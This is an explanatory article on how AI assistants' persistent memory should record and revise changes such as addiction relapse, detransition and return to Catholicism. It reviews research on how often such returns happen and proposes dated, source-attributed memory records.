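# Relapse, detransition and return to faith: how an assistant's memory should handle users who go back

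## Three kinds of return and what an assistant remembers

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now store information about users and carry it from one conversation to later ones. This information is the assistant's persistent memory, and each statement in it, such as a name, a religion or the date someone stopped drinking, is a record. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also keeps statements that are no longer true.

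Some of those statements are about transitions, which here means major changes in how a person lives or describes themselves, whether into recovery from addiction, to another gender, or out of a religion. Some people later return, wholly or partly, to their earlier identity or way of life. Whoever designs an assistant's memory has to decide what happens to the records when they do.

### Nadia, Jo and Peter

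This section uses three invented users as examples. The first, Nadia, stopped drinking in May 2024. She gave her assistant the date, asked it to leave wine out of recipes and restaurant suggestions, and talked to it for two years about cravings and difficult parties. In October 2026 she drank at a work dinner, and by the end of November she was drinking most evenings.

Jo grew up as Joanna and went by "she". In 2024 Jo took the name Jonah, began testosterone, and asked everyone, including the assistant, to use "he". Two years later she went back to Joanna and "she". Her friends called her Jo throughout.

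Peter grew up Catholic and left the Church in 2024. He told his assistant that he no longer believed and asked it to stop offering Lenten recipes. He went to Mass alone at Easter 2026 and to confession some weeks later, and he now calls himself a Catholic again.

None of them is back exactly where they started. Nadia has two years of sobriety behind her, Jo's voice is lower than it was, and Peter has reasons for his faith that he did not have as a boy.

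### What counts as a return

In addiction, a lapse is a single episode of use after stopping, and a relapse is a resumed pattern of use. Nadia lapsed at her work dinner and relapsed in November. Researchers draw the line in different places. Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, define a lapse as one instance of drinking against the person's goal and a relapse as a full return to harmful levels. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”*, which borrows from addiction research to discuss severe problem behaviour, uses duration instead, so a lapse is transient and a relapse is prolonged. These definitions can conflict when, for example, someone has had one glass of wine every Friday for three months, which is a resumed pattern but not a harmful level of drinking. Hendershot, Witkiewitz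 and colleagues (2011), in *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, found no agreed working definition of relapse in a large body of research and preferred to treat it as a continuing process.

Hendershot and colleagues also describe a lapse as "a fork in the road", after which the person may relapse or stop again. How people interpret the lapse affects which happens. Those who see it as a personal failure may feel guilty and abandon the goal, a reaction known as the abstinence violation effect. Hendershot and colleagues consider this reaction more likely in people who think of relapse as all or nothing. If an assistant's memory can record Nadia only as sober or not sober, it would build that way of thinking into every later chat.

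Whether a drink counts as a lapse also depends on the person's goal. If Nadia decides with her doctor to drink moderately, a glass with dinner is no longer a lapse.

Detransition is stopping or reversing a gender transition. It can be social (name, pronouns, clothes), medical (hormones, surgery) or legal (documents), and a person may reverse one of these without reversing the others. Retransition is transitioning again after a detransition, though some researchers use the word for any later change, including a change back.

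Detransition is different from regret, which is a feeling about a past decision, though people often confuse the two. Jo might have gone back because her family pressed her, or because she came to understand herself differently, and regret nothing. Another person may regret an operation and continue living in the gender they transitioned to. Stopping treatment is different from both, so a cancelled prescription is weak evidence of either. A trans man may stop taking testosterone because of side effects, because he can no longer pay for it, or because he already has the changes he wanted, and still keep his name and pronouns.

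Religious return is going back to a religion after leaving it. Belief, practice and belonging can each change without the others, so attendance is weak evidence of belief. Peter drove his mother to Mass on both Christmases while he was away from the Church, and sat beside her without believing any of it. After Easter, he believed for several weeks before he attended regularly. If he had joined an Anglican parish instead, that would have been a further transition rather than a return.

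Assistants that draw on email, calendars and receipts are especially prone to these confusions. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's Venkatachary (2026) gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday and then gets metal concert suggestions from Gemini. Wine that Nadia bought for guests, or a Mass in Peter's calendar, could mislead an assistant in the same way.

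### Labels and states

A label is what a person calls themselves, and a state is the condition they are in. A label can outlast a state. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous may introduce themselves as alcoholics thirty years after their last drink, because many of them regard alcoholism as a lasting condition that abstinence controls. For such a member, "I'm an alcoholic" and "I don't drink" are both true. If Nadia had called herself an alcoholic in 2025, an assistant that filed this as "user drinks heavily" would have recorded a relapse that had not happened.

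An institution's label for someone doesn't show how they would describe themselves now. Catholic teaching holds that baptism leaves a permanent mark, so the Church still regarded Peter as a baptised Catholic in the years he called himself an unbeliever. Jo's passport may still carry the name Jonah for months after she has stopped answering to it.

### How a statement travels from one chat to the next

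A language model works on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once and by default includes only the current conversation. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) explains that companies add long-term memory by storing information in files outside the model. Correcting a record therefore requires editing the stored text but not retraining the model.

During the chat or afterwards, the system extracts Nadia's remark that she stopped drinking in May as worth keeping, and stores it with her account. Later it may summarise many remarks into a short description, and "stopped drinking in May 2024, finds weddings hard" can shrink to "Nadia is sober". When she opens a new chat, the system places some of this material in the context window alongside her message, and the model answers using both.

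That last step involves selection. Gemini 3's context window holds a million tokens, or fragments of words, and according to Venkatachary a user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google calls choosing and condensing what goes in "context packing". A stored record can be correct and still not affect an answer because the system did not select it.

OpenAI has twice changed how ChatGPT remembers users. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, dates the first memory feature, saved memories, to April 2024. It wrote records only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The records went stale and could conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes the company's example of a user who is training for a marathon and has also sprained an ankle. In April 2025 OpenAI added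 a background process, which it calls dreaming, that assembles memory from past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version is rebuilt on the same principle and, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, produces a prose profile instead of a list of facts.

The Decoder also reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the score for staying current rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. These tests use prompts whose right answer changes over time. In OpenAI's example of the Singapore trip, the system revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once July is over, and goes back to suggesting dinner options in the user's home town.

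A trip is an easy case because it has an end date, so the calendar alone can justify the update, and a completed trip stays completed. Nadia's sobriety had no end date, and only she could report that it was over. A traveller also goes back, but to a home that was theirs throughout and that nobody had asked the assistant to forget, whereas Jo had asked it to forget "Joanna". A high score on trips and birthdays is real progress against stale records, but it gives little indication of how the system would handle Jo.

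Since August 2026, Claude has saved memory as separate topics while the user chats. Some Enterprise customers still have an older version, which rewrites a summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user corrects in one file so that later conversations use the new one. The same edit would change a user's name from Joanna to Jonah after a transition, or back to Joanna after a detransition.

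The companies differ most over whether to store such things. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save health, religious beliefs or gender identity by default, so none of the three transitions would enter its memory unless the user turned on a setting for sensitive topics. The setting does not apply retroactively, so if Jo switched it on while she was living as Jonah, Claude's memory of her would begin with Jonah. If she switched it off later, Claude would remove the sensitive items it had saved. Anthropic's list of examples does not include first names, though a changed first name can reveal a gender transition as plainly as a stated gender identity.

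ChatGPT and Gemini have no comparable default. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats when Memory is on. Venkatachary writes that Google's model should still avoid unprompted assumptions about matters such as health, but discuss them if the user asks.

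Users of all three assistants can inspect and edit at least part of what the assistant remembers. Gemini's new Memory summary sorts details under headings such as background and relationships. It also lets users check the history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). That history could matter more than the summary to a user who goes back.

Deleting a chat may not remove a fact completely, because the fact may be stored in several places. Suppose Jo deletes the chat in which she first gave the name Jonah. Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers. Claude keeps any topic already saved from the chat until she deletes it separately. ChatGPT can also keep a saved memory after the chat it came from is deleted, and OpenAI advises people who want to remove something to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps as well. ChatGPT's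 "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact but leaves the source in place.

Old records also persist when nobody wants them to. Venkatachary lists missed life changes among Gemini's known faults, such as suggesting an anniversary dinner for a partner the user has left. The list also includes corrections that don't last. For example, a user who has said they don't usually eat steak gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, described a similar problem in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another said the companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although explicit corrections could help.

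### The finality policy

Complaints like these push designers towards a finality policy, under which the assistant's memory treats the latest transition as permanent and removes or blocks the earlier identity.

After Jo becomes Jonah, the system deletes "Joanna" from her profile and, if the designer is thorough, from the summaries and source chats too. It also tries to keep the old identity from reappearing, perhaps through a standing instruction never to use "Joanna", a filter that discards new records containing the name, or a background process that treats any new "Joanna" as outdated data and restores "Jonah".

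There are good reasons for both. While Jo was living as Jonah, it would have hurt each time the assistant used the name "Joanna", and suggesting a wine pairing could have put Nadia's sobriety at risk. Deleting the earlier record would not have been enough to protect them for long, since an old email or an uploaded file can reintroduce the same information.

A product can also end up with a finality policy that nobody chose. OpenAI lists "don't bring up Stan again" among the kinds of preference that ChatGPT's memory should follow. "Don't call me Joanna" has the same form, and neither request has an expiry date. If the system stores the Joanna request as a permanent rule and also deletes the old name, it has both parts of a finality policy.

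When Jo asks the assistant to use her earlier name again, it has already removed the history that would help it understand her request. Because it is also set to resist going back to that name, it treats her request as the kind of error the resistance was meant to prevent.

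## How often people relapse, detransition or return to a religion

The harm a finality policy does depends partly on how many people go back, and many do. A designer deciding how much effort to put into handling returns will want to know the base rate, which is the share of a particular group who return within a particular period. The rate varies with both the group and the period. For example, "half of them relapse" may be true of patients in their first year after entering a clinic but false of everyone who has ever had a drinking problem.

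### Relapse

The highest rates come from people who have recently entered treatment. According to *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care*, a 2025 review, between half and two-thirds of people treated for severe alcohol or drug problems relapse within a year of starting treatment, and the risk stays high through the early years of recovery. Results vary a good deal between studies. In *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment*, a systematic review from July 2026, 35 to 63 percent of people who used cocaine or crack were abstinent six to twelve months after residential treatment, but this range comes from only three studies, one of them from 1999. People who completed the programme did better than those who left early.

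Some researchers count readmissions to treatment instead of relapses. *Recovery Management Checkups* (2004) gives American readmission rates of 25 to 35 percent within a year and 50 percent within two to five years, drawn from a 1989 publication. Readmission rates can miss relapses, since someone who starts drinking again may never go back to a clinic.

McLellan and colleagues argued in *Drug dependence, a chronic medical illness* (2000) that these relapse rates do not mean treatment has failed. They found that drug dependence, type 2 diabetes, hypertension and asthma had similar relapse rates and similar shares of patients who took their medication as prescribed. They concluded that insurers and doctors should handle dependence as they handle other chronic illnesses. The comparison is still widely cited, but it is loose, because a return to heroin and a return of wheezing are different kinds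 of event. *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* also repeats a warning that "chronic" does not mean everyone with an addiction will relapse repeatedly.

Clinics also see an unrepresentative group. *Advances in Alcoholism Treatment* describes a large survey of the American population in 2001 and 2002. Among people whose alcohol dependence had begun more than a year earlier, only about a quarter had ever received treatment. In the year before the survey, 25 percent of this group were still dependent and 27 percent were in partial remission. Another 12 percent had no symptoms but drank at risky levels, 18 percent drank at low-risk levels, and 18 percent did not drink. If Nadia stopped drinking without going to a clinic, these people are a better comparison for her than patients with severe problems. The survey describes a single year, so it doesn't give a relapse rate.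 Some of the abstainers had presumably relapsed before, and some would later.

#### How the risk changes with time

The risk of relapse depends as much on how long someone has been sober as on where researchers found them. In *An eight-year perspective on the relationship between the duration of abstinence* (2007), Dennis, Foss and Scott followed more than 94 percent of 1,162 people who entered treatment for eight years. The longer someone had been abstinent, the more likely they were to stay abstinent for another year. The high follow-up rate makes this one of the stronger studies, though everyone in it had sought treatment.

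Kelly, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term relapse*, cite earlier research suggesting that after about five years of continuous remission, a person's risk of having an alcohol or drug disorder in the following year is about the same as the general population's. In *Alcohol Abuse and Smoking*, a small study from the 1990s, researchers re-interviewed people who were already in long-term recovery from alcohol problems and found that 17 of 111, or 15 percent, had relapsed over five years. That five-year rate is far below the one-year rate for new patients, though it leaves out anyone the researchers could not find again.

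Nadia had been sober for more than two years when she drank at the work dinner. She was probably past the period of highest risk by then, but she had not reached five years of sobriety.

People can relapse even after five years of remission. Kelly and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had relapsed after at least a year in remission. Their remissions had lasted 3.6 years on average, and the longest had lasted 23. They typically named four things from the year before the relapse that had definitely contributed to it. A change in how much attention they gave to their recovery was common and influential. Physical pain was less common but often mattered when it was present.

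The study gives no relapse rate because everyone in it had relapsed. The researchers recruited through advertisements and accepted only people who had been back in remission for at least 90 days, so nobody who was still drinking heavily took part. The study shows that a person's sobriety date can change, which is a reason for a memory system not to treat it as permanent.

#### Repeated attempts

People who relapse often spend months abstinent as well. A Norwegian study, *Impact of comorbid psychiatric disorders on the outcome of substance abusers*, followed patients for six years after treatment. Of the 160 survivors who took part in the follow-up, 112 (70 percent) had relapsed, according to their scores on two questionnaires about alcohol and drug use. Yet half of those who relapsed had spent 14 months or more of the six years completely abstinent. Some of those the researchers classed as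 abstainers still drank, though much less than before. An assistant could have correctly stored either "sober" or "drinking" for the same patient, depending on when it last heard from them.

The outlook improves over longer periods. *Chronic Addiction Recovery Management* (2007) reports that most people who have been dependent on a substance eventually go a year or more without symptoms, usually after several rounds of treatment. One of the longest recent follow-ups recruited 615 people with heroin dependence in Sydney. *Different Tokes for Different Folks* reports that 535 were entering treatment and 80 came from needle and syringe programmes, so the sample was not limited to patients. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* covers the follow-up at 18 to 20 years and concludes that a lifetime of treatment and relapse is not inevitable.

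In 2019, Kelly and colleagues asked a national sample of American adults who had resolved a significant alcohol or drug problem how many serious attempts it had taken. *What Is Recovery?* reports that the mean was 5.4, the median was 2 and the most common answer was 1.

The mean and median differ because a few people made very many attempts. If ten people made 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 30 attempts, the mean would be 5.4 and the median, halfway along the list, would be 2. Without the person who made 30 attempts, the mean would fall to 2.7 and the median would still be 2.

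The median is a better guide to the typical user for someone designing a memory. People with the most attempts still matter, because they will return most often and have the most trouble with a system that can store only one sobriety date. The survey included only people who had succeeded, so neither figure covers those who never did. Respondents also had to remember attempts that were sometimes decades old.

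#### People who drop out of studies

Long studies lose track of some participants, and the relapse rate depends on what researchers assume about those people. In *Outpatient alcoholism treatment*, researchers interviewed 67 of 89 patients two years after discharge, and 39 of the 67 (58 percent) were abstinent. Among all 89 patients, the abstinence rate would be 44 percent if the 22 missing patients had all relapsed and 69 percent if they had all stayed sober, so between 31 and 56 percent could have been drinking again.

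Addiction researchers commonly count missing patients as relapsed. This is a reasonable precaution, since a person who is drinking heavily may well avoid the clinic, but a similar assumption is harder to justify in research on detransition.

### Detransition

To calculate a detransition rate, researchers need an agreed definition of detransition, the number of people who transitioned, and the number of those who detransitioned over a given period. *Introducing Novel Methods to Identify Fraudulent Responses (Sampling With Sisyphus)*, a 2025 paper on problems in survey research, notes that studies define detransition differently and often have biased samples. It lists clinic case notes, surveys of transgender communities and surveys of online detransition groups among the affected sources.

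#### What to count

Rates of regret, stopping treatment and change of identity can differ widely for the same patients. In an invented example, a clinic started 100 people on hormones and could trace 70 of them five years later. Fourteen of the 70 had stopped taking hormones. Four of those 14 had also gone back to living as their birth sex, while the other ten had kept their names and pronouns. Two of the 70 regretted their treatment, and one of those two still lived in the gender they had transitioned to.

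The clinic could truthfully report that 20 percent stopped treatment, 6 percent detransitioned socially, or 3 percent regretted treatment. A newspaper could call any of these figures "the detransition rate". The 6 percent figure is the most useful for an assistant's memory, because people who detransition socially are the most likely to ask for an earlier name or pronoun. Most of those who stopped treatment would want no change to either.

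#### The dispute over missing patients

Suppose a clinic loses touch with 30 of its 100 patients, and 4 of the other 70 are known to have gone back to living as their birth sex. The true rate is between 4 percent, if none of the 30 went back, and 34 percent, if all of them did.

People who think published rates are too low argue that patients who detransition may not tell the clinic that treated them, because they are angry with it, embarrassed, or have no further use for it. On this view, detransition is more common among patients the clinic has lost touch with than among those it can trace, so a low rate among traced patients doesn't show that the overall rate is low. Short follow-up adds to the concern, because a five-year study misses anyone who detransitions in year eight.

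People who defend the lower rates reply that patients leave clinics for many ordinary reasons, such as moving, changing insurer, transferring from a youth service to an adult one, or getting their prescriptions from a family doctor. Counting everyone who leaves as a detransitioner would treat these routine changes as evidence of regret. Satisfied patients who have finished the treatment they wanted also have little reason to stay in touch.

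Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how many of the missing patients detransitioned. Finding out would require tracing those patients or linking their records across health services, and even linked prescription records would show only who stopped treatment. Until someone does this, a clinic should publish the number of patients it lost track of alongside its rate, so that readers can work out the range of possible rates.

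#### Reasons for going back

Researchers also disagree about why people detransition, and much of the disagreement comes from where they find participants. *Detransition and Desistance Among Previously Trans-Identified Young Adults* distinguishes "core" detransition, in which people stop identifying as transgender because they have come to understand themselves differently, from "non-core" detransition, which results from outside pressures such as discrimination, family disapproval or the cost of treatment.

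*Transition Regret and Detransition* finds that outside pressure was the main reason for detransition in studies, such as Turban and colleagues (2021), where most participants later identified as transgender or gender-diverse again. Regret was generally low in these studies, and many participants felt that transition, detransition and retransition had all helped them clarify their gender. The findings differ in studies where most participants had returned to identifying with their birth sex. Littman (2021), in *Individuals Treated for Gender Dysphoria with Medical and/or Surgical Transition*, surveyed 100 people who had detransitioned medically or surgically. Sixty percent said they had detransitioned because they had become more comfortable with their birth sex, which was the most common reason.

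Surveys can reach different findings about detransition and both be accurate, because they recruit different people. The US Transgender Survey, which ran in 2015 and 2022, recruits people who identify as transgender when they fill it in. It can include people who detransitioned and later retransitioned, but it will miss those who no longer identify as transgender. A survey of an online detransition group can reach those people, but is likely to miss anyone who has since retransitioned.

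An invented example gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people transition and 100 of them later detransition. Sixty of the 100 eventually retransition, and 50 of those 60 had gone back because of outside pressure. The other 40 stay detransitioned and no longer identify as transgender, and ten of them had gone back because of outside pressure. Two surveys that reached everyone eligible would still give very different results:

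| Whom the survey reaches | Share who detransitioned | Share of those who later retransitioned | Share of those who cite outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who transitioned (1,000 people) | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| People who now identify as transgender (960 people) | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| People who remain detransitioned (40 people) | 100% | 0% | 25% |

The second row would suggest that detransition is rare, temporary and mostly the result of pressure, while the third would suggest that it is lasting and mostly the result of a change in self-understanding. These numbers are invented, but this bias occurs in real surveys, even when everyone answers honestly, and a larger sample does not remove it.

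Interviews are better at describing the variety of detransition experiences than at measuring how common each one is. *Narratives of Adults Registered Female at Birth Who Started a Medical Transition* (2025) summarises four pathways that MacKinnon and colleagues identified in interviews with 28 people who had experience of detransition. Some trans women detransitioned because of discrimination and repressed their identity, then later retransitioned or came to identify as nonbinary. Other participants stopped hormones, sometimes because of side effects, and reconsidered what they wanted from their bodies. A third group felt that cultural expectations had pushed them towards becoming simply a man or a woman, and later adopted a nonbinary identity, some with regrets. For the fourth group, a change of social surroundings, such as joining an online detransition community, made it possible to detransition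 and overcome their shame about it.

Only some people who detransition would want their original name and pronouns back. By some definitions, a person who moves from "he" to "they" has detransitioned, even though they haven't returned to "she". Others will detransition and then retransition, so an assistant that treated Jo's return to "Joanna" as her final identity could repeat the mistake it made with "Jonah".

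None of these samples can be used to estimate how often people detransition, because Littman and MacKinnon's group studied only people who had detransitioned and had no count of those who had not. A designer should plan for both temporary and lasting detransition without building a single percentage into the system. Using the relapse rate instead would be worse than having no number, because nothing in this research suggests that the two rates are similar.

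### Return to a religion

The clearest figures on religious return concern American Catholics. For *U.S. Catholics Open to Non-Traditional Families* (2015), Pew Research Center interviewed 5,122 adults by telephone and asked whether they had ever left the Church for a period. Of those who grew up Catholic, 52 percent had left at some point. Eleven percent had left and come back, and 41 percent were still away.

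About one in five of those who left had therefore returned (11 divided by 52 is 21 percent). A news story in the Durango Herald mistakenly gave the figure as 11 percent of those who left, about half the real rate. Among people who are Catholic now, Pew Research Center found that nearly a fifth had left and returned. So if a user tells an assistant only that they are Catholic, there is a fair chance they were once something else.

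The survey is limited for this purpose because it is eleven years old, covers one religion in one country, and relies on people's own idea of what leaving means. Someone who stopped going to Mass for a decade might or might not say they had left. The survey also records people partway through their lives, so some who were away in 2015 will have returned since, and some who had returned will have left again.

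#### Who might still return

People who had left the Catholic Church differed greatly in how open they were to returning. Pew Research Center separates ex-Catholics, who no longer consider themselves Catholic in any way, from cultural Catholics, who have another religion or none but still feel Catholic through family or background. Among people raised Catholic, 28 percent were ex-Catholics and 13 percent were cultural Catholics. Of these, 8 percent of the ex-Catholics and 43 percent of the cultural Catholics could imagine returning.

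Together, these figures mean that about 8 percent of people raised Catholic were away from the Church but could imagine going back. If all of them did, the share who had returned would rise from 11 to about 19 percent. Imagining a return is much easier than making one, so this is not a forecast. But the figures do suggest that people who are "no longer Catholic" differ widely in how likely they are to return.

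*Catholic connections* (Tevington and Smith, 2025) found that cultural Catholics and former Catholics each made up 9 percent of American adults in February 2025. Only 44 percent of cultural Catholics grew up in the Church, so most of the group would be joining for the first time if they became Catholic.

#### Why recent surveys miss returns

Pew's latest study of religious switching, *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025), uses a larger survey, of 36,908 adults from 2023 and 2024. In that survey, 56 percent still identified with their childhood religion and 35 percent had left it, but the study can't be used to count people like Peter.

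The survey asked people which religion they grew up in and which they have now. If the answers match, the researchers count the person as a "lifelong" member. Peter would answer "Catholic" twice and be counted as a lifelong Catholic, even though he spent about two years as an unbeliever. The Trenton Monitor's *Pew report reveals why some Americans, including Catholics, leave their childhood faith* gives Pew's retention rates as 57 percent for Catholics, 70 percent for Protestants and 77 percent for Muslims, and each rate includes an unknown number of people who left and came back. An assistant that stored only a user's childhood and current religions would also miss that the user had left and returned.

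Pew Research Center's *Faith in Flux* (2009) estimated what this method misses. It re-contacted people from a 2007 survey and asked those who still held their childhood religion whether they had ever had a different one, and 16 percent said they had. Since 56 percent of adults held their childhood religion, about 9 percent of all adults had left and returned. This estimate covers more religions than the 2015 Catholic survey, but it is older. It also counts moves between Protestant families, such as from Baptist to Methodist and back, which the 2025 study does not count as switching.

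Among Americans who grew up Catholic or Protestant and now had no religious affiliation, roughly two-thirds had changed their religious identity at least twice. That includes changes within the unaffiliated group, such as from atheist to agnostic, so many of these people never returned to a religion.

Pew's data on reasons are mostly about why people leave a religion. In the 2025 follow-up survey, 46 percent of those who had left their childhood religion said that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason, and 38 percent said the same of gradually drifting away. A person who drifts away may not be able to say exactly when they left or, if they go back, when they returned.

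#### Changed answers without changed beliefs

The surveys described so far ask people to remember their past. *Secular and Liminal* (Lim, MacGregor and Putnam, 2010) instead surveyed the same people about their religion in 2006 and again in 2007. Of the 3,108 American adults in the first round, 61.6 percent took part in the second.

Just over 30 percent of those who chose "nothing in particular" in 2006 named a religion in 2007. A similar number moved the other way, so the total barely changed, from 15.4 to 14.9 percent. Comparing only the totals would miss this turnover. Of the whole sample, 9.6 percent chose "nothing in particular" both times and 9.4 percent chose it once. Catholics were much more consistent, and 92 percent of them gave the same answer in both years.

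Most of the people whose answers changed did not seem to have changed religiously. Only 15 percent of those who went from "nothing in particular" to a religion reported any change in belief or practice over the previous year, and about 8 percent said they had become more religious. Their attendance, prayer and belief in God were much the same on average in both years. Lim and colleagues call them "liminal", meaning that they stand partly inside a religion and partly outside it, and so describe themselves differently on different occasions. The researchers estimate that well under 10 percent of the people whose answers changed had really switched.

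They checked this against two other American surveys, which re-interviewed people after two years or more. If real conversions explained the changes, there should have been more of them over longer gaps, but the proportion was about the same. This is good evidence, but nearly four in ten of the original sample did not take part in the second round, and people whose lives had changed a great deal may have been harder to reach.

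Unlike most of these respondents, Peter changed his beliefs twice and knows that he did. But an assistant will probably meet more liminal users than users like Peter. If a liminal user says "I'm not religious" in March and "we're Catholic" in December, an assistant that records a loss of faith and a return would be inventing two transitions. These rates can help an assistant interpret such statements, but they can't establish what an individual user means.

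### How the rates compare

People go back after all three kinds of transition, and some returns of each kind are temporary. Everyone in the 2026 study of late relapse had again stopped drinking heavily, some of MacKinnon's interviewees retransitioned, and some people who name a religion one year will say they have none the next. Some people go back and forth several times. A memory policy for these users has to allow for a return and for further changes after it.

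The frequencies have much less in common. A patient who has just entered treatment for a severe addiction is more likely than not to relapse within a year, while about one in five Americans who left the Catholic Church had returned, over periods that could span decades. There is no comparable figure here for detransition. The events also mean different things to the people involved. Nadia may see her relapse as a danger to her health, while Peter sees his return as recovering something he had lost. An average across the three would not describe any of them accurately, and a rate that justifies one way of handling old sobriety records would not justify handling old names the same way.

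The table gives the main figures. The periods differ so much that the percentages should not be ranked against one another.

| Type of return | Group and period | Share | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse soon after treatment begins | People with severe alcohol or drug problems, one year | 50–67% | Leaves out milder cases and people who never had treatment | *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* |
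| Drinking again after outpatient treatment | 89 patients, two years | 31–56% | Range depends on 22 patients who were not interviewed | *Outpatient alcoholism treatment* |
| Relapse several years after treatment | 160 surviving patients in Norway, six years | 70% | Leaves out people who died or did not take part | *Impact of comorbid psychiatric disorders on the outcome of substance abusers* |
| Relapse after long-term recovery | 111 people, five years | 15% | Small, old study of people who were already doing well | *Alcohol Abuse and Smoking* |
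| Detransition | 100 people who had all detransitioned, surveyed once | No rate; 60% cited greater comfort with their natal sex | No count of people who transitioned and did not go back | Littman |
| Return to Catholicism | US adults who grew up Catholic and left, lifetime up to 2015 | About 21% | Relies on memory and covers one religion | Pew Research Center |
| Return to any childhood religion | US adults who hold their childhood religion, lifetime up to the 2009 report | 16% had once left | Counts moves between Protestant families | Pew Research Center |
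| Naming a religion after "nothing in particular" | US adults, one year | Just over 30% | Most reported no real religious change | Lim and colleagues |

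## Recording a change and recognising a return

A person who returns to an earlier identity may have told an assistant about leaving it at the time. How the assistant worded that record affects how well it can handle the return. If Peter goes back to the Catholic Church, the record "In February 2024 the user said he no longer believed" is still true, but "Peter is an ex-Catholic for good" becomes false.

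### What to write at the transition

An assistant should record a change with its source and date, without going beyond what the user said or judging whether the change will last.

The source matters because an assistant reads much more than its user's own statements. Peter's mother might write in an email that he has given up on religion, or the assistant might remark that he sounds like an agnostic, and either could end up in memory as "Peter is agnostic". Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of chat histories. In one history of each pair the user made a claim, while in the other the same claim came only from another source, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. They ran seven memory-writing methods on seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some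 of the claims that users had never adopted went into memory with more authority than their source justified, and the remaining combination stored none of those claims.

When Zhan and colleagues told the models only to keep the claim, 55.8 percent of the unadopted claims gained false authority. When they also told the models to preserve who had said it, how certainly, and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9 percent, and the models kept almost as many claims. The test histories came from customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, so the exact figures may not apply to conversations about faith or drinking, but the change adds only a few lines to the prompt.

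A record often needs two dates, one for the change and one for the day the user mentioned it. Without both, a system can mistake old information for new. Suppose that in November 2026 Jo, who is Joanna again, uploads a 2024 letter signed "Jonah". A system that sorts records by when they arrived would treat "Jonah" as her newest name. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured how often a memory system gave the model the current fact without also giving it an outdated fact or one about the wrong person. When 30 percent of their update sequences arrived out of order, this rate fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the updates by the time stated in them reversed the loss.

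Models summarise as they write, which makes it hard for them to keep to what the user said. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a passing remark that a memory system stores as "User has anxiety disorder". *DyadMem* (2026) sets wording rules that would prevent many such errors. The writer must keep phrases such as "the user feels" and distinguish "plans to" from "has done", because the assistant will later see the memory without the original conversation. If Nadia says she is going to stop drinking on Sunday, that is a plan, and the assistant shouldn't start counting sober days from it.

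Designers disagree about whether a model's own conclusions belong in memory. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects. One, an assistant called GAIA, treats the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims, so that its guesses are not later treated as facts. Another, a companion app called Miru, stores impressions that the model forms of the user. GAIA's rule is safer for recording identity, because users cannot easily correct an impression they never voiced and may never see.

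An assistant that takes no view on whether a change is permanent should avoid recording it with "finally", "for good" or "ex-". It should also avoid "for now" and "currently sober", which suggest that it expects a relapse. If Peter himself says he is done with the Church for good, the assistant can quote him and add the date. The record then shows how strongly he felt that day without predicting whether he will return.

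Three bad records, rewritten on these lines, look like this:

| Bad record | Better record |
|---|---|
| "Jo has finally become Jonah." | "On 3 March 2024 the user asked to be called Jonah, with the pronoun 'he'." |
| "Peter is an ex-Catholic for good." | "On 14 February 2024 the user said he no longer believed and asked for no more Lenten recipes." |
| "Nadia is an addict." | "On 20 May 2024 the user said she had stopped drinking on 12 May and asked for no wine in recipes or restaurant suggestions." |

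"Finally become" implies that Jo's earlier life was a delay that ended with her transition. "Is an addict" defines Nadia by something she did, and she never used the word "addict" herself. If she had called herself an alcoholic, the assistant could store that as a quotation.

All three better records stay true after a return. Jo did ask for the name Jonah on 3 March 2024, whatever she asks for later. The assistant can therefore add a newer record without deciding that she was mistaken. Any summary the system makes from its records has to follow the same rules.

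### Whether to store the identity at all

Users seldom choose the wording of a record, or even ask for one. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, had obtained from OpenAI and donated for research. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of these users. Only 84 of the memories, or 4 percent, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember, store or forget something.

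The researchers detected requests by searching for set phrases, and the examples they list are all in English. Thirty of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. The audit covers ChatGPT's older saved memories, but users probably don't request a larger share of the memories that its newer background process stores.

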